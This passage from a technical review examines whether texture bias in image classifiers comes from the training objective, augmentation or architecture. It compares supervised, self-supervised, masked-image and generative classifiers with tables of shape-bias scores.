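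The amount of alteration also complicates the comparison with people. In the strongest version of the experiment, each alteration affected three-quarters of the pictures. Adults in daylight see plenty of sharp, noise-free surfaces and still follow shape, although people also see in poor light and infants see blurred images for months. Even a ResNet-50 that Gavrikov and Keuper list as trained with diffusion-style noise had a shape bias of only 51%, far below that of people, and its accuracy was 67.2%.

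A more direct test would train one ResNet-50 on photographs whose appearance varies naturally, such as pictures taken at dusk, in fog and out of focus, and another on an equal number of clear photographs of the same classes, with the same crops and settings. A much higher shape bias in the first network would support the claim that ImageNet's uniform appearance causes texture bias. Similar scores would suggest that the augmentations are a remedy for texture bias rather than evidence of its cause. The existing experiments show only that a ResNet-50's strong preference for texture depends on surface detail being reliable during training. They do not show that surface detail is more reliable in photographs than in what people see.

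## The case that the supervised objective is the cause

The explanations so far concern the network or the photographs, but the task of naming one of 1,000 classes may itself favour texture. Any feature that separates the classes lowers the standard loss, so once fur is enough to tell cats from the other classes, learning a cat's outline lowers the loss very little further. A different task might require more than texture. To tell whether a photograph of a cat is upside down, for example, a network has to use the position of the legs or something similar. If naming classes causes texture bias, networks that learn without labels should have a higher shape bias.

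To test whether the many dog breeds in ImageNet force networks to use fur texture, Hermann and colleagues compared networks trained on labels with networks trained on self-supervised objectives, which are computed from the images themselves.

### How the label-free objectives work

In rotation prediction, the network has to identify how many quarter turns a photograph has been rotated. A texture such as fur helps little with this, so rotation prediction gives the clearest reason to expect more use of shape. However, a network could also learn that sky belongs at the top.

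In exemplar matching, each batch contains eight random crops of each of 512 photographs, and each crop has a two-thirds chance of being turned grey. The loss falls when the network's internal responses to crops of one photograph are closer to each other than to its responses to other photographs. There is little reason to expect this to favour shape, because two crops of a cat may show different parts of its outline but usually both show its fur.

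BigBiGAN trains three networks together. A generator turns random lists of numbers, called codes, into pictures, and an encoder turns real photographs into codes. A discriminator receives pairs of a picture and a code and is trained to identify which of the two networks produced each pair. The generator and encoder are trained to make this as hard as possible, which pushes the encoder towards codes from which the generator could rebuild the photograph. The objective therefore involves modelling how images look, as do the objectives of text-to-image models and energy-based hybrids.

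SimCLR makes two altered views of every photograph by random cropping, colour distortion and blur. The network computes a list of numbers for each view and has to pick out the other view of the same photograph. For views i and j of one photograph, the loss is

−ln [ exp(s(i, j) / τ) / Σ_k exp(s(i, k) / τ) ]

where s measures how similar two lists are, τ is a constant, and k runs over every view in the batch except i. With 4,096 photographs in a batch, each view has one correct partner among 8,191 candidates. Methods like this, which pull matching views together and push other pictures apart, are called contrastive.

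SimCLR's loss has the same form as the standard classification loss, with photographs in place of classes. SimCLR therefore removes the labels but still trains the network to tell photographs apart. As in exemplar matching, fur should remain a useful cue because most crops of a cat contain it.

### How the test brings labels back

A network trained in any of these ways doesn't output object labels, so the cue-conflict test can't be applied to it directly. Hermann and colleagues therefore froze its convolutional layers and trained new final layers on the ordinary ImageNet labels, using one new layer for ResNet-50 and three for AlexNet.

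Training new layers on ImageNet labels reintroduces the supervised objective, including its dog-breed classes. The new layers cannot change the frozen features, but they can give more weight to the ones that describe texture. A low shape score could therefore come from this labelled training even if the frozen features contain plenty of information about shape.

The classifier stage also used milder crops of a fixed size. To check whether this affected the comparison, Hermann and colleagues retrained the final layers of a label-trained AlexNet in the same way. Its shape bias fell only from 30.6% to 29.9%, so the milder crops probably explain little of the differences between objectives.

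### The scores without matched augmentation

| Network and objective | Shape bias | Shape match | Texture match | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, labels | 21.9% | 13.5% | 48.2% | 75.8% |
| ResNet-50, rotation | 32.3% | 14.2% | 29.8% | 44.4% |
| ResNet-50, exemplar | 14.4% | 7.5% | 44.7% | 41.8% |
| ResNet-50, BigBiGAN | 31.9% | 17.7% | 37.7% | 55.4% |
| ResNet-50, SimCLR | 37.0% | 17.3% | 29.4% | 69.2% |
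| AlexNet, labels | 29.8% | 17.5% | 41.2% | 57.0% |
| AlexNet, rotation | 47.0% | 21.6% | 24.3% | 44.8% |
| AlexNet, exemplar | 29.9% | 12.6% | 29.5% | 37.2% |

Three of the four ResNet-50s trained without labels scored 10 to 15 points higher on shape than the one trained with labels, which appears to support the view that the supervised objective causes the bias. However, the fourth, trained by exemplar matching, scored lower than the supervised network, and all eight networks followed texture more often than shape. Training without labels is evidently not enough to remove the bias.

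The scores also rose for different reasons. Rotation prediction raised the ResNet-50's score almost entirely by lowering texture match. With SimCLR, the fall in texture match alone would have raised the score to 31.5%, nearly two-thirds of the way to the actual 37.0%. Of the three, BigBiGAN supports the view best, because more than half of its gain came from matching more shapes, even though its top-1 accuracy was 20 points lower than that of the network trained on labels.

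AlexNet's exemplar result has the opposite problem, because its score was the same as with labels even though shape match and texture match were both about 28% lower. The network was worse at recognising either cue, but the balance between them had not changed.

### SimCLR's augmentation with ordinary labels

SimCLR needs strong augmentation, and colour distortion and blur both raise the shape bias of networks trained on labels. SimCLR's higher shape bias might therefore come entirely from its augmentation rather than from training without labels. Hermann and colleagues tested this by training another ResNet-50 on labels, with SimCLR's augmentation and training schedule.

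| ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Shape match | Texture match | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, usual training | 21.9% | 13.5% | 48.2% | 75.8% |
| Labels, SimCLR's augmentation and training | 40.4% | 23.1% | 34.0% | 76.3% |
| SimCLR | 37.0% | 17.3% | 29.4% | 69.2% |

The most important experiment on the supervised objective compared SimCLR, which trains without labels, with networks trained on labels. SimCLR scored 15.1 points higher than the usual label-trained network, where a higher score means less texture bias. Changing the usual network's augmentation and training while keeping the labels raised its score by 18.5 points. Replacing the labels with SimCLR's objective then lowered the score by 3.4 points, so with augmentation matched, the label-free network had slightly more texture bias.

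SimCLR also recognised fewer shapes than the network trained on labels. It assigned about 208 of the 1,200 cue-conflict images to the shape's class, compared with about 277 for the network trained on labels. Labels therefore did not prevent the network from learning to use shape, and in this comparison they seem to have helped.

The 18.5-point difference includes more than the effect of augmentation. Both networks in the matched pair trained for 1,000 passes through the data, far longer than usual, and came from a different software collection than the network that scored 21.9%. In the 90-pass experiments, the separate effects of colour distortion and blur add up to about 12 points, and longer training could explain much of the rest. The 3.4-point difference is less confounded because the two networks share their augmentation and training schedule.

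The comparisons also omit SimCLR's objective with only ordinary crops and flips, so it is unclear whether the objective would have the same small effect under weaker augmentation. That experiment might not be very informative, though. Two crops of one photograph often have similar colours, so without colour distortion a network could match many of them by colour and learn little about either shape or texture.

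### Whether rotation prediction is an exception

The AlexNet experiments support the supervised-objective view better than the SimCLR comparison. Hermann and colleagues trained all three AlexNets from scratch for 90 epochs with the same random crops and flips. The network trained to predict rotations still scored 17.2 points higher than the one trained on labels.

Having to predict the rotation seems to matter, because the rotated images alone are unlikely to explain the difference. Adding rotations to ordinary supervised training hardly changed a ResNet-50's shape bias. Hermann and colleagues suggest that texture features that look the same at every angle don't help with predicting rotation, so the network is less likely to learn them.

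About 70% of AlexNet's gain in shape bias came from matching fewer textures, which alone would have raised its shape bias to 41.9%. But shape match also rose, from 17.5% to 21.6%, even though the network was much less accurate on ordinary photographs. When Hermann and colleagues replaced AlexNet's three final layers with a single linear classifier, the rotation-trained network reached a shape bias of 51.1%. It matched the shape in 20.6% of images and the texture in 19.7%, so about 60% of its answers matched neither. The network recognised both cues weakly, and its preference for shape was far smaller than that of humans.

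The objective can therefore change the score substantially when the crops stay the same. However, the AlexNet results do not support the broader claim that any task without labels increases the use of shape, because exemplar matching did not increase it.

### Testing the features without ImageNet labels

Hermann and colleagues compared the frozen features directly to see whether the final layers, which were trained on labels, were masking a preference for shape. For each cue-conflict image, they found the five other images with the most similar features, leaving out any made from either of the same source pictures because those might be similar for trivial reasons. They then used these neighbours to decide whether the image was closest to others with the same shape, the same texture, both or neither.

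| Objective | ResNet-50, same shape | ResNet-50, same texture | AlexNet, same shape | AlexNet, same texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 4.3% | 60.5% | 10.2% | 12.6% |
| Rotation | 3.3% | 42.7% | 13.4% | 10.2% |
| Exemplar | 0.3% | 40.8% | 3.6% | 30.6% |
| BigBiGAN | 15.9% | 34.9% | – | – |

Rotation prediction's apparent advantage disappears on ResNet-50, where its features grouped fewer images by texture than the label-trained features did, but no more by shape. Features from exemplar matching almost never grouped images by shape. Since this test involves no ImageNet classifier, the results also count against the idea that a network must learn to separate dog breeds before it can develop a texture bias.

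BigBiGAN again showed a stronger preference for shape than the other objectives, with nearly four times as many shape groupings as the network trained on labels. Its advantage evidently does not depend on the labelled classifier. On AlexNet, rotation prediction gave a small preference for shape, as it did with the linear classifier.

Nearest neighbours are a crude measure, however, because they depend on whatever most affects the network's overall responses. Two pictures with the same elephant skin may also have similar colours all over, which could make them neighbours. A network could also contain usable shape information that has little effect on these distances, as the decoding experiments with label-trained networks suggest. Hermann and colleagues did not report the nearest-neighbour test for SimCLR.

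### Other contrastive networks

*On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2020) compared eight contrastive ResNet-50s with 24 networks trained on labels. Three of the eight were SimCLR networks of different widths, and the rest used other contrastive methods (InsDis, MoCo, MoCoV2, PIRL and InfoMin). As in Hermann and colleagues' experiments, each contrastive network had a final classifier trained on ImageNet labels.

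Most of the contrastive networks had the same strong texture bias as supervised ones. The SimCLR networks had less, choosing texture in 58.3% to 61.2% of their shape-or-texture answers. But the figure for Inception-V3, a CNN trained on labels, was 60.7%, so SimCLR was still within the range of supervised networks.

Contrastive and supervised networks also made errors on many of the same images. On cue-conflict images, edge drawings and silhouettes, their errors overlapped about as much as those of two supervised networks. This is further evidence that the two objectives lead to similar strategies, though part of the overlap may come from training on the same ImageNet photographs and using labels to train the final layer.

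At that point it was unclear whether SimCLR's objective or its augmentation made it differ from the other contrastive networks. Geirhos and colleagues returned to the question in 2021, using supervised networks from Hermann and colleagues that had been trained with SimCLR's augmentation. SimCLR was unusually good at recognising pictures that were noisy, low in contrast or reduced to fine detail, and the matched supervised networks did just as well at both widths tested. This comparison measured tolerance of distortion, not shape bias, but it points to augmentation for the same reason as the cue-conflict result.

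Another set of scores, from *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations* (2021), allows a comparison between the label-free objectives of three methods. All three train a network to respond similarly to different views of one photograph. MoCo-v2 contrasts the views with other photographs, BYOL uses no contrasting pictures, and SwAV assigns the views to clusters. The last column of the table gives the highest score after the paper added pictures with altered backgrounds to the training.

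| ResNet-50 | Shape bias | With altered backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 22.1% | – |
| MoCo-v2 | 28.8% | 33.4% |
| BYOL | 27.6% | 31.0% |
| SwAV, with small extra crops | 17.0% | 19.4% |
| SwAV, without them | 27.4% | – |

SwAV normally adds six small crops to the two large ones it takes from each photograph. Without the small crops, it scored 10.4 points higher, which put it, MoCo-v2 and BYOL within 1.4 points of one another. The change in cropping therefore made a much larger difference than the choice among these three rather different objectives. The two SwAV networks also trained for different lengths (800 and 400 passes), so cropping may not explain the whole gap. Even so, the result fits the view that small crops favour texture, whether or not the network trains on labels.

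With the objectives unchanged, altering the backgrounds raised the scores by 2.4 to 4.6 points. The same kind of change did not noticeably improve the accuracy of a network trained on labels or one trained to predict rotations. An augmentation that helps under one objective may therefore do little under another, which is a reason not to treat the effects of augmentation and objective as entirely separate.

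### Contrastive training against masked-image training

Masked-image training hides patches of a photograph and has the network reconstruct them. This could favour shape or texture, because reconstructing a cat's hidden leg requires some knowledge of how its body is arranged, but reproducing the fur requires fine surface detail. Researchers mostly use this objective with vision transformers, so most of the evidence comes from a different architecture than convolutional networks.

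*What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared two ViT-B/16 models pretrained on ImageNet, one with the contrastive method MoCo v3 and the other with the masked-image method SimMIM. Each position in a vision transformer draws on some positions more than others. In the later layers, positions in the contrastive model drew on more distant parts of the image than those in the masked model, and the strongest connections in the contrastive model often followed the outline of the object.

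Park and colleagues then trained linear classifiers on the frozen features and tested them on pictures with altered textures. The contrastive model relied more on shape than a transformer trained on labels did, and the masked model relied more on texture. The masked model also lost more accuracy when they added noise to the fine detail of ordinary photographs. These results suggest that removing the labels can make a network rely either more or less on texture.

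The comparison does not isolate the objective, because Park and colleagues used published models with their official training recipes. Contrastive recipes commonly include colour distortion and blur, which would make a network rely less on fine detail under any objective. Linear classifiers trained on the masked model's features are also less accurate in general, so some of its trouble with altered textures may come from weaker recognition.

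When Park and colleagues instead continued training all the weights on ImageNet labels, the gap between the two models became much smaller. The later layers of the masked model began to use more global information, much as those of label-trained transformers do. If training on class labels always pushed a network towards local texture, this should have made the masked model use more local information.

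*Understanding Masked Image Modeling via Learning Occlusion Invariant Feature* (2022) also finds that masked training gives a lower shape bias than contrastive training, but it ranks supervised training differently. Its supervised network had the lowest shape bias, below MAE, another masked-image method. SimMIM and MAE differ in design, and the supervised models may differ too, so it remains unsettled whether masked training produces more or less texture bias than supervised training.

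The same work includes C-MAE, a variant designed to learn features that stay the same when part of the picture is hidden. Its shape bias was about as high as MoCo v3's, so hiding patches need not favour texture. Having to reproduce the patches' surface detail may favour it instead. That would fit the masked networks' move towards texture as training went on, as if they learned to complete objects first and fill in surfaces later. Hermann and colleagues saw the opposite order in a label-trained Inception-ResNet v2, where texture match peaked long before shape match. This difference is one of the better signs that the objective affects what a network learns, even if it does not explain the usual texture bias.

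Masked networks can prefer texture and still be sensitive to the arrangement of parts. In Wen and colleagues' odd-one-out test, a ViT-B trained to fill in hidden patches did far better than one trained on labels. Reconstruction may teach a network a good deal about both layout and texture, but the cue-conflict test measures only which of the two it follows.

### Objectives without a matched supervised network

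Newer comparisons include more objectives, but they do not match the augmentation, so they cannot separate the effect of an objective from that of the rest of its training recipe. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested 25 published transformers trained on labels, masked images, image-text pairs or self-distillation, in which a network learns from the outputs of another version of itself. Many recognised both natural pictures and pictures with altered textures well, so several objectives can produce usable shape information. Kim and colleagues also included contrastive networks among their 32 ResNet-50s, which they grouped by training strategy.

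Of the contrastive networks with cue-conflict scores described here, only SimCLR has a label-trained counterpart with the same augmentation. Rotation prediction and exemplar matching have a label-trained counterpart with the same crops and flips on AlexNet, but their ResNet-50 versions were existing published models. BigBiGAN, MoCo, BYOL, SwAV, self-distillation and masked-image training have no label-trained counterpart with matching augmentation. Lu and colleagues also trained SimCLR and BYOL networks on their schedule modelled on infant vision, but that schedule changes the images the networks learn from.

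A matched comparison is most needed for BigBiGAN, because its higher score came largely from recognising more shapes and its advantage persisted without a labelled classifier. Masked-image training would be easier to test because it does not depend on comparing two altered views of an image. Researchers could train one transformer to reconstruct patches and another to classify images, using the same crops and colours for both.

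## Whether networks find texture easier to learn than shape

If something about CNNs makes texture easier to learn, they should learn to classify textures faster than shapes, or from fewer examples. If they rely on texture only because it works on ImageNet, they should learn shape just as easily when the labels require it. The ResNet-50 that scored 81% after training on repainted photographs shows that a CNN can learn to rely on shape, but not whether this was harder than learning to rely on texture.

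### Learning one cue at a time

Hermann and colleagues tested this by training AlexNet and ResNet-50 from scratch on images that have both a shape label and a texture label. For each set of images, they trained some networks to report the shape and others to report the texture. They used three sets and interpreted "texture" broadly:

| Images | Shape label | Texture label | Classes of each | Training images |
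|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue-conflict images | Object | Surface | 16 | 716 |
| Navon letters | Large letter | Small letters | 26 | 2,875 |
| Corrupted photographs | ImageNet class | Type of corruption | 19 | 80,750 |

A Navon letter is a large letter made of small copies of another, such as an H made of small Ts. The corrupted photographs are ImageNet pictures with added distortions such as noise, fog or motion blur. Hermann and colleagues trained the networks for 90 passes on between 5% and 100% of the images and recorded their best accuracy on images kept out of training.

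Both architectures learned shape at least as easily as texture. In most comparisons, AlexNet needed fewer images to become accurate on shape than on texture. Its accuracy on shape also rose faster during training, for both the cue-conflict images and the Navon letters. The corrupted photographs are a weak test of how many examples each task needs, because even 5% of them is about 4,000 images.

The advantage for shape was largest on the cue-conflict images, but that comparison was uneven. Each class has ten source photographs of objects and only three of textures. Hermann and colleagues held out one of each, apparently in every class, so the networks learned a shape from nine examples and a texture from two. The test set contained every image made from at least one held-out photograph, about 480 in total. By this count, only 120 had a held-out object, while 400 had a held-out texture. The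 shape network had therefore already trained on the same object with a different surface in three-quarters of the test images, while the texture network had trained on the same texture in only a sixth.

The Navon letters are a fairer comparison because the shapes and textures are the same 26 letters and differ only in size. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned the large letters (shape) at least as easily as the small ones (texture). BagNet-17, which classifies separate 17-pixel patches, did better on texture than on shape, both here and on the cue-conflict images. Naming the large letter evidently requires combining distant parts of the image, which AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to do. The BagNet-17 result also shows that an architecture can make texture easier to learn, but its receptive fields are far smaller than those of ordinary CNNs.

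Hermann and colleagues list a problem with each set. The program that made the cue-conflict images uses an ImageNet-trained CNN, so the images are not independent of the kind of network being tested. Navon letters look little like natural images, and the corruption types are furthest from what people usually mean by texture. The only augmentation they describe for this experiment is left-right flipping, so the result applies to networks that see whole images. Random crops might make shape harder to learn.

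In the abstract of the paper's first version, Hermann and Kornblith wrote that the inductive bias of CNNs often favours shape. The final abstract says only that CNNs learn to classify by shape at least as easily as by texture. This narrower claim is safer, because a network that learns to classify by shape when only shape predicts the label may still classify by texture when both do.

### Choosing between two cues that both work

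In the experiment above, a network trained to name shapes gained nothing from texture, but in ImageNet both shape and texture help. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties that affect which cue a network uses. Predictivity is how reliably a cue indicates the label in the training data, and availability is how easily the network can extract the cue from the image.

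As a small example, suppose a program has to tell cats from cars using five inputs, each of which is +1 for "cat" or −1 for "car". One input reports the outline and is right for 90% of the training pictures. The other four report the surface in four places, always agree with one another, and are right for 80% of the pictures. The program multiplies each input by a weight that starts at zero, then adds the results.

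The first training step changes each weight in proportion to how often its input is right minus how often it is wrong. This difference is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for the outline and 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for each surface input. If the two cues make their errors independently, the best possible rule instead weights each cue by the logarithm of its odds of being right.

| | Outline | Surface |
|---|---|---|
| Predictivity | 90% | 80% |
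| Number of inputs | 1 | 4 |
| Total weight after one step | 0.8 | 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 |
| Weight under the best rule | ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2 | ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.4 |

The best rule labels a cat's outline with a car's surface "cat", but after one training step the program labels it "car". The surface is less predictive than the outline but more available, because it occurs in four places. With enough further training, a program this simple would reach the best rule, but a network with hidden layers may not.

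Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained a five-layer network on lists of 32 ones and zeros that contained two cues. A weighted sum of the inputs was enough to extract the easy cue, while the hard cue depended on whether inputs differed from one another, which no weighted sum can express. When the easy cue matched the label 80% of the time and the hard cue matched it 90% of the time, the network still relied more on the easy cue.

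Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues varied the predictivity and availability of cues separately. They generated two numbers as cues for each example, multiplied one to make it larger, and mixed both into 100 inputs. They then compared how much a trained network relied on each cue with how much the statistically best classifier would. Linear networks came close to the best classifier, but networks with nonlinear hidden layers relied too much on the enlarged cue, and deeper networks did so more.

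They also derived a formula for very wide networks with one hidden layer, using several approximations. In it, the network is more sensitive to whichever cue has the larger value of

a × μ

where a is the cue's strength and μ is a number that rises with its predictivity. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to μ ≈ 1.28 and one of 80% to μ ≈ 0.84. The less predictive cue therefore wins once it is more than 1.28 / 0.84, or about 1.5, times as strong. In the cat example, four identical inputs amount to one input of twice the strength, which would be enough.

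This could explain why networks don't use shape more even though more accurate ImageNet networks tend to have a higher shape bias, a question Hermann and Kornblith raised in 2019. Shape may be predictive but less available. The network would then be partly responsible for the texture bias, since depth and nonlinearity increase its reliance on easily extracted cues. But the theory applies to any available cue and does not imply that texture is one.

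### Which cue is more available

Hermann and Lampinen's experiments with pictures suggest that texture is not inherently more available than shape. Each picture showed one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. A linear classifier could identify all three features from the upper layers of untrained AlexNet and ResNet-50 networks more accurately than chance. It identified colour best, then shape, then texture.

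Hermann and Lampinen then trained the networks on labels that two of the cues predicted perfectly. After training, colour was still easier to decode than shape, and shape was still easier to decode than texture. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, texture even became harder to decode than in the untrained network, although it predicted every label. These networks therefore favoured shape over texture when both were equally predictive. However, the experiment measured what a linear classifier could recover, not which cue the networks followed when cues conflicted, and the images showed simple shapes without random crops.

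Networks' preference for a cue also depends on how much of the picture it covers. In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, ResNet-18 networks learned classes defined by pairs of simple cues, drawn from three shapes, three textures and four colours. The test pictures combined cues from different classes. The networks preferred cues that covered more pixels, and their preferences reversed when the large cues were made small and the small ones large. Among cues of similar size, they had no general preference for shape, texture or colour. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues likewise found that a ResNet-18 relied too much on the larger of two coloured objects, even when that object's colour was the less predictive one.

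If a feature's availability depends on how much of the image it covers, texture would have an advantage in ordinary photographs, because fur covers most of a cat while the outline is only its edge. CNNs could then find texture easier to learn on ImageNet without having an inherent bias toward it. Ease of learning would depend on both the photographs and the network, so it would not clearly support either side of the dispute.

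Coverage can't be the whole explanation, though. Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020), in *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, added a single coloured pixel to photographs from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The pixel's position and colour varied slightly around values specific to each class. They trained VGG-16 and the 101-layer ResNet-101 on these pictures, enlarged to 224 by 224, and tested them in three ways:

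- With the usual pixel for the class, accuracy was almost perfect.
- With another class's pixel, it was at or below chance, so the networks often followed the pixel and not the object.
- With no added pixel, accuracy fell close to chance, though ResNet-101 did somewhat better than VGG-16.

The network had relied on one pixel out of 50,176 over everything else in the photograph. In a further experiment, VGG-16 learned to classify the unaltered photographs with nearly 90% accuracy and was then trained on the versions with the pixel. After that, it lost almost all its ability to classify photographs without the pixel.

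A possible reason is that the pixel hardly varied within a class, whereas the outlines of airplanes vary a lot. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* supports this, since networks preferred a colour less when it varied more between training pictures. The pixel was also more predictive than anything VGG-16 had learned from the photographs alone. Even when only 90% of the training pictures contained the pixel, accuracy on pictures without it was about 70%, compared with about 90% after ordinary training.

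Malhotra and colleagues set out to test whether CNNs have a built-in preference for shape, and their experiment is good evidence against one. They state that they are not claiming CNNs cannot learn shape when it is the most useful cue. The experiment also doesn't show a preference for texture, because the pixel was an alternative cue to the objects' textures as well as their shapes.

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained a fully connected network, a ResNet-20 and a vision transformer on pictures in which colour, shape, size and orientation predicted the label equally well. All three strongly preferred colour, a simple cue. The researchers argue that networks favour cues with short descriptions because many more settings of the weights produce simple rules than complex ones. They did not test texture, so their results support a general preference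 for simple cues but do not show whether texture is simpler than shape.

### Whether people choose cues in the same way

People might follow shape just because it has been the most useful cue in what they have seen. In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) tested this by teaching people and a ResNet-50 five new categories of figures made of coloured patches. Both the overall shape and a second cue, such as the colour of one segment, indicated the category. In one version of the task, the second cue always matched the category, while only 80% of the training figures had their category's shape.

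The network relied almost entirely on the second cue. People still followed shape when the second cue was the colour of a segment, the position of a patch or the average size of the patches, and they did no better than chance on figures where one of these was the only cue. But when the second cue was the colour of the whole figure, 18 of the 25 participants used it instead of shape.

A ResNet-50 pretrained on repainted ImageNet photographs also favoured the more predictive second cue, even when only its final layer was trained. The results fit the view that training data largely determine which cues a CNN uses. But they challenge the idea that people and networks differ only because they see different data, since people kept using shape even when another cue was more predictive.

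Limits on what people can learn may partly explain this. Even with shape removed from the task, participants did not learn the segment colours, scoring 21% when guessing would give 20%. But the participants were adults with a lifetime of experience in which shape was useful, so the experiment cannot show whether their preference was innate or learned.

### What changes during training

Training settings also affect which cue a network follows. In the learning-rate experiment by Hermann and colleagues, higher rates raised shape match, while texture match was highest at the lowest rate tested. Texture was equally predictive in every run, so predictivity alone cannot explain the difference. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) similarly reports that high learning rates make networks less dependent on cues that happen to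 match the labels in training.

Higher weight decay also went with a higher shape bias, which is harder to explain. Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights. In the cat example, the penalty for a total weight of 1 is 1² = 1 on the outline but only 4 × (1/4)² = 1/4 on the surface, where four inputs share the weight. Weight decay should therefore favour a cue that is repeated across the picture, as texture is. In the pixel experiments, when only some training pictures had contained the pixel, weight decay did make VGG-16 worse at classifying photographs without it. The ResNet-50 result may arise because the network's layers rescale their outputs, so keeping the weights small mainly makes each training step larger relative to them. Weight decay would then act much like a higher learning rate.

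Texture seems to affect the network's answers earlier in training than shape does. In the Inception-ResNet v2 that Hermann and colleagues tracked, texture match peaked and began to fall long before shape match peaked. The natural interpretation is that texture is easier to learn from ImageNet, even though shape was at least as easy to learn when it was the only useful cue.

However, texture match and shape match measure which cue determines the network's answer when the two conflict. Texture match can therefore fall without the network losing any information about texture, and shape match can be low in a network that already contains information about shape. In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) found that a CNN learns most of its shape information in the first few passes through the training data and stores it largely in the last few layers. Shape may therefore be easy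 enough to learn early but take longer to affect the network's answers.

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that retraining only the last layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on repainted photographs raised its shape bias from 21.4% to 34%. The earlier layers stayed the same, so they must already have contained shape information that the original last layer gave too little weight to change the answer.

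An early advantage can still have lasting effects. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) found that easy cues account for more of the variation in a network's internal responses than hard cues, even when the network has learned both. The difference came partly from learning the hard cue later. It disappeared when the network learned the hard cue first and the analysis counted all the input patterns relevant to that cue. The cues were artificial, so the result only suggests how texture might keep an advantage on ImageNet if it becomes useful first.

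### How to separate ease from usefulness

Accuracy on ImageNet does not distinguish between the two explanations. The 17-pixel BagNet and the ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs were about equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but accuracy depends both on how much information a cue contains and on how well the network learned to extract it.

A better experiment would set the predictivity of each cue and train the same network on every version. Researchers could use style transfer to make training pictures in which the shape matches the label 90% of the time, and vary how often the texture does. They would then find the texture predictivity at which the network's shape bias is 50%:

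- If this happens at 90%, the network follows whichever cue is more useful.
- If it happens at, say, 75%, texture is easier to learn, because it competes equally with shape while being less reliable.
- If it happens above 90%, shape is easier to learn.

Repeating the experiment with random and centre crops, different learning rates and different amounts of textured surface would show what makes either cue easier to learn. Applying the answer to ImageNet would also require an estimate of how well its real textures and shapes predict the labels. Researchers could make this estimate without a network by asking people to sort small patches and silhouettes from the photographs into groups, then counting how often each group occurs with each label.

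Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues ran a similar experiment with Waterbirds, a set of pictures that combine birds with land or water backgrounds. They kept the bird's predictivity at 99% and varied the background's. A ResNet-18 relied on the background more than the background's predictivity justified. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made the network better at classifying birds on misleading backgrounds. The experiment separates availability from predictivity for backgrounds in realistic pictures, but the corresponding measurement for texture and shape is still missing.

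## Whether generative training or noise and blur raises shape bias

Some of the highest shape bias scores come from models built to generate pictures. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, turned three text-to-image models into classifiers. The models scored between 92% and 99%, compared with 96% for people. This seems to support the view that the ordinary classification objective causes texture bias, but two of the three models also add noise to the image they classify, and one of those shrinks it to 64 by 64 pixels. Both changes hide fine texture, so they could explain high scores even if the objective had no effect.

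An ordinary classifier computes the probability of each class given the image. A generative classifier instead models how images of each class look, and picks the class that makes the given image most probable. Bayes' rule connects the two:

p(class | image) = p(image | class) × p(class) / p(image)

The last term is the same for every class, and so is p(class) if all classes are equally likely beforehand. The class with the highest p(image | class) is then the most probable.

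*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) gives the main argument for why generative training might reduce reliance on a single cue. An ordinary classifier can stop learning once it has found any feature that separates the classes, but a generative model has to account for the whole image. An ImageNet classifier only has to choose one of 1,000 labels, while a generative model has to account for 12,288 numbers even in a 64 by 64 colour image. Many of those numbers describe fur and other surfaces, so the model has to learn texture as well as shape. The argument therefore doesn't explain why a model that has learned both would follow shape when the two conflict.

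### How a text-to-image model classifies

Imagen and Stable Diffusion are diffusion models. In training, they receive a picture with random noise added, along with a description, and learn to reconstruct the original picture. Clark and Jaini (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*, used this ability to classify images:

1. Add a random amount of noise, t, to the test image, where t lies between 0 and 1.
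2. For each class, have the model reconstruct the image from the noisy version and a prompt such as "A bad photo of a cat".
3. Measure the squared difference between each reconstruction and the test image.
4. Repeat with new noise, and average the differences for each class. Each one has a weight of e^(−7t), so heavily noised versions count for less.
5. Choose the class with the smallest average.

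The noisy image is the same for every class, so differences in reconstruction quality can come only from the prompt. The method is slow because it typically needs tens of reconstructions per class.

Parti, the third model, converts an image into a sequence of codes and predicts each code from the prompt and the codes before it, without using diffusion noise. Multiplying the probabilities it assigns to the image's codes gives p(image | class) directly.

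The table combines shape bias scores from Jaini and colleagues with the shape match figures that Clark and Jaini reported for some of the models. CLIP, which learned to match pictures with text, is not a generative classifier and serves as a comparison.

| Classifier | Input width | Diffusion noise | Shape match | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 64 pixels | Yes | 84.4% | 99% |
| Stable Diffusion | 512 pixels | Yes | 72.5% | 93% |
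| Parti | 256 pixels | No | – | 92% |
| CLIP, one prompt | 224 pixels | No | 51.6% | 80% |
| CLIP, 80 prompts | 224 pixels | No | – | 57% |

Imagen and Stable Diffusion scored high on shape bias partly because they recognised shapes, not just because they failed to recognise textures. Imagen named the shape in 84.4% of the images, compared with about 12% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

The comparison with CLIP is less clear. CLIP usually averages over 80 differently worded prompts per class, but the generative models used only one. Switching CLIP to one prompt, with the same training and test images, raised its shape bias from 57% to 80%. In this fairer comparison, Stable Diffusion and Parti are only 12 or 13 points ahead of CLIP.

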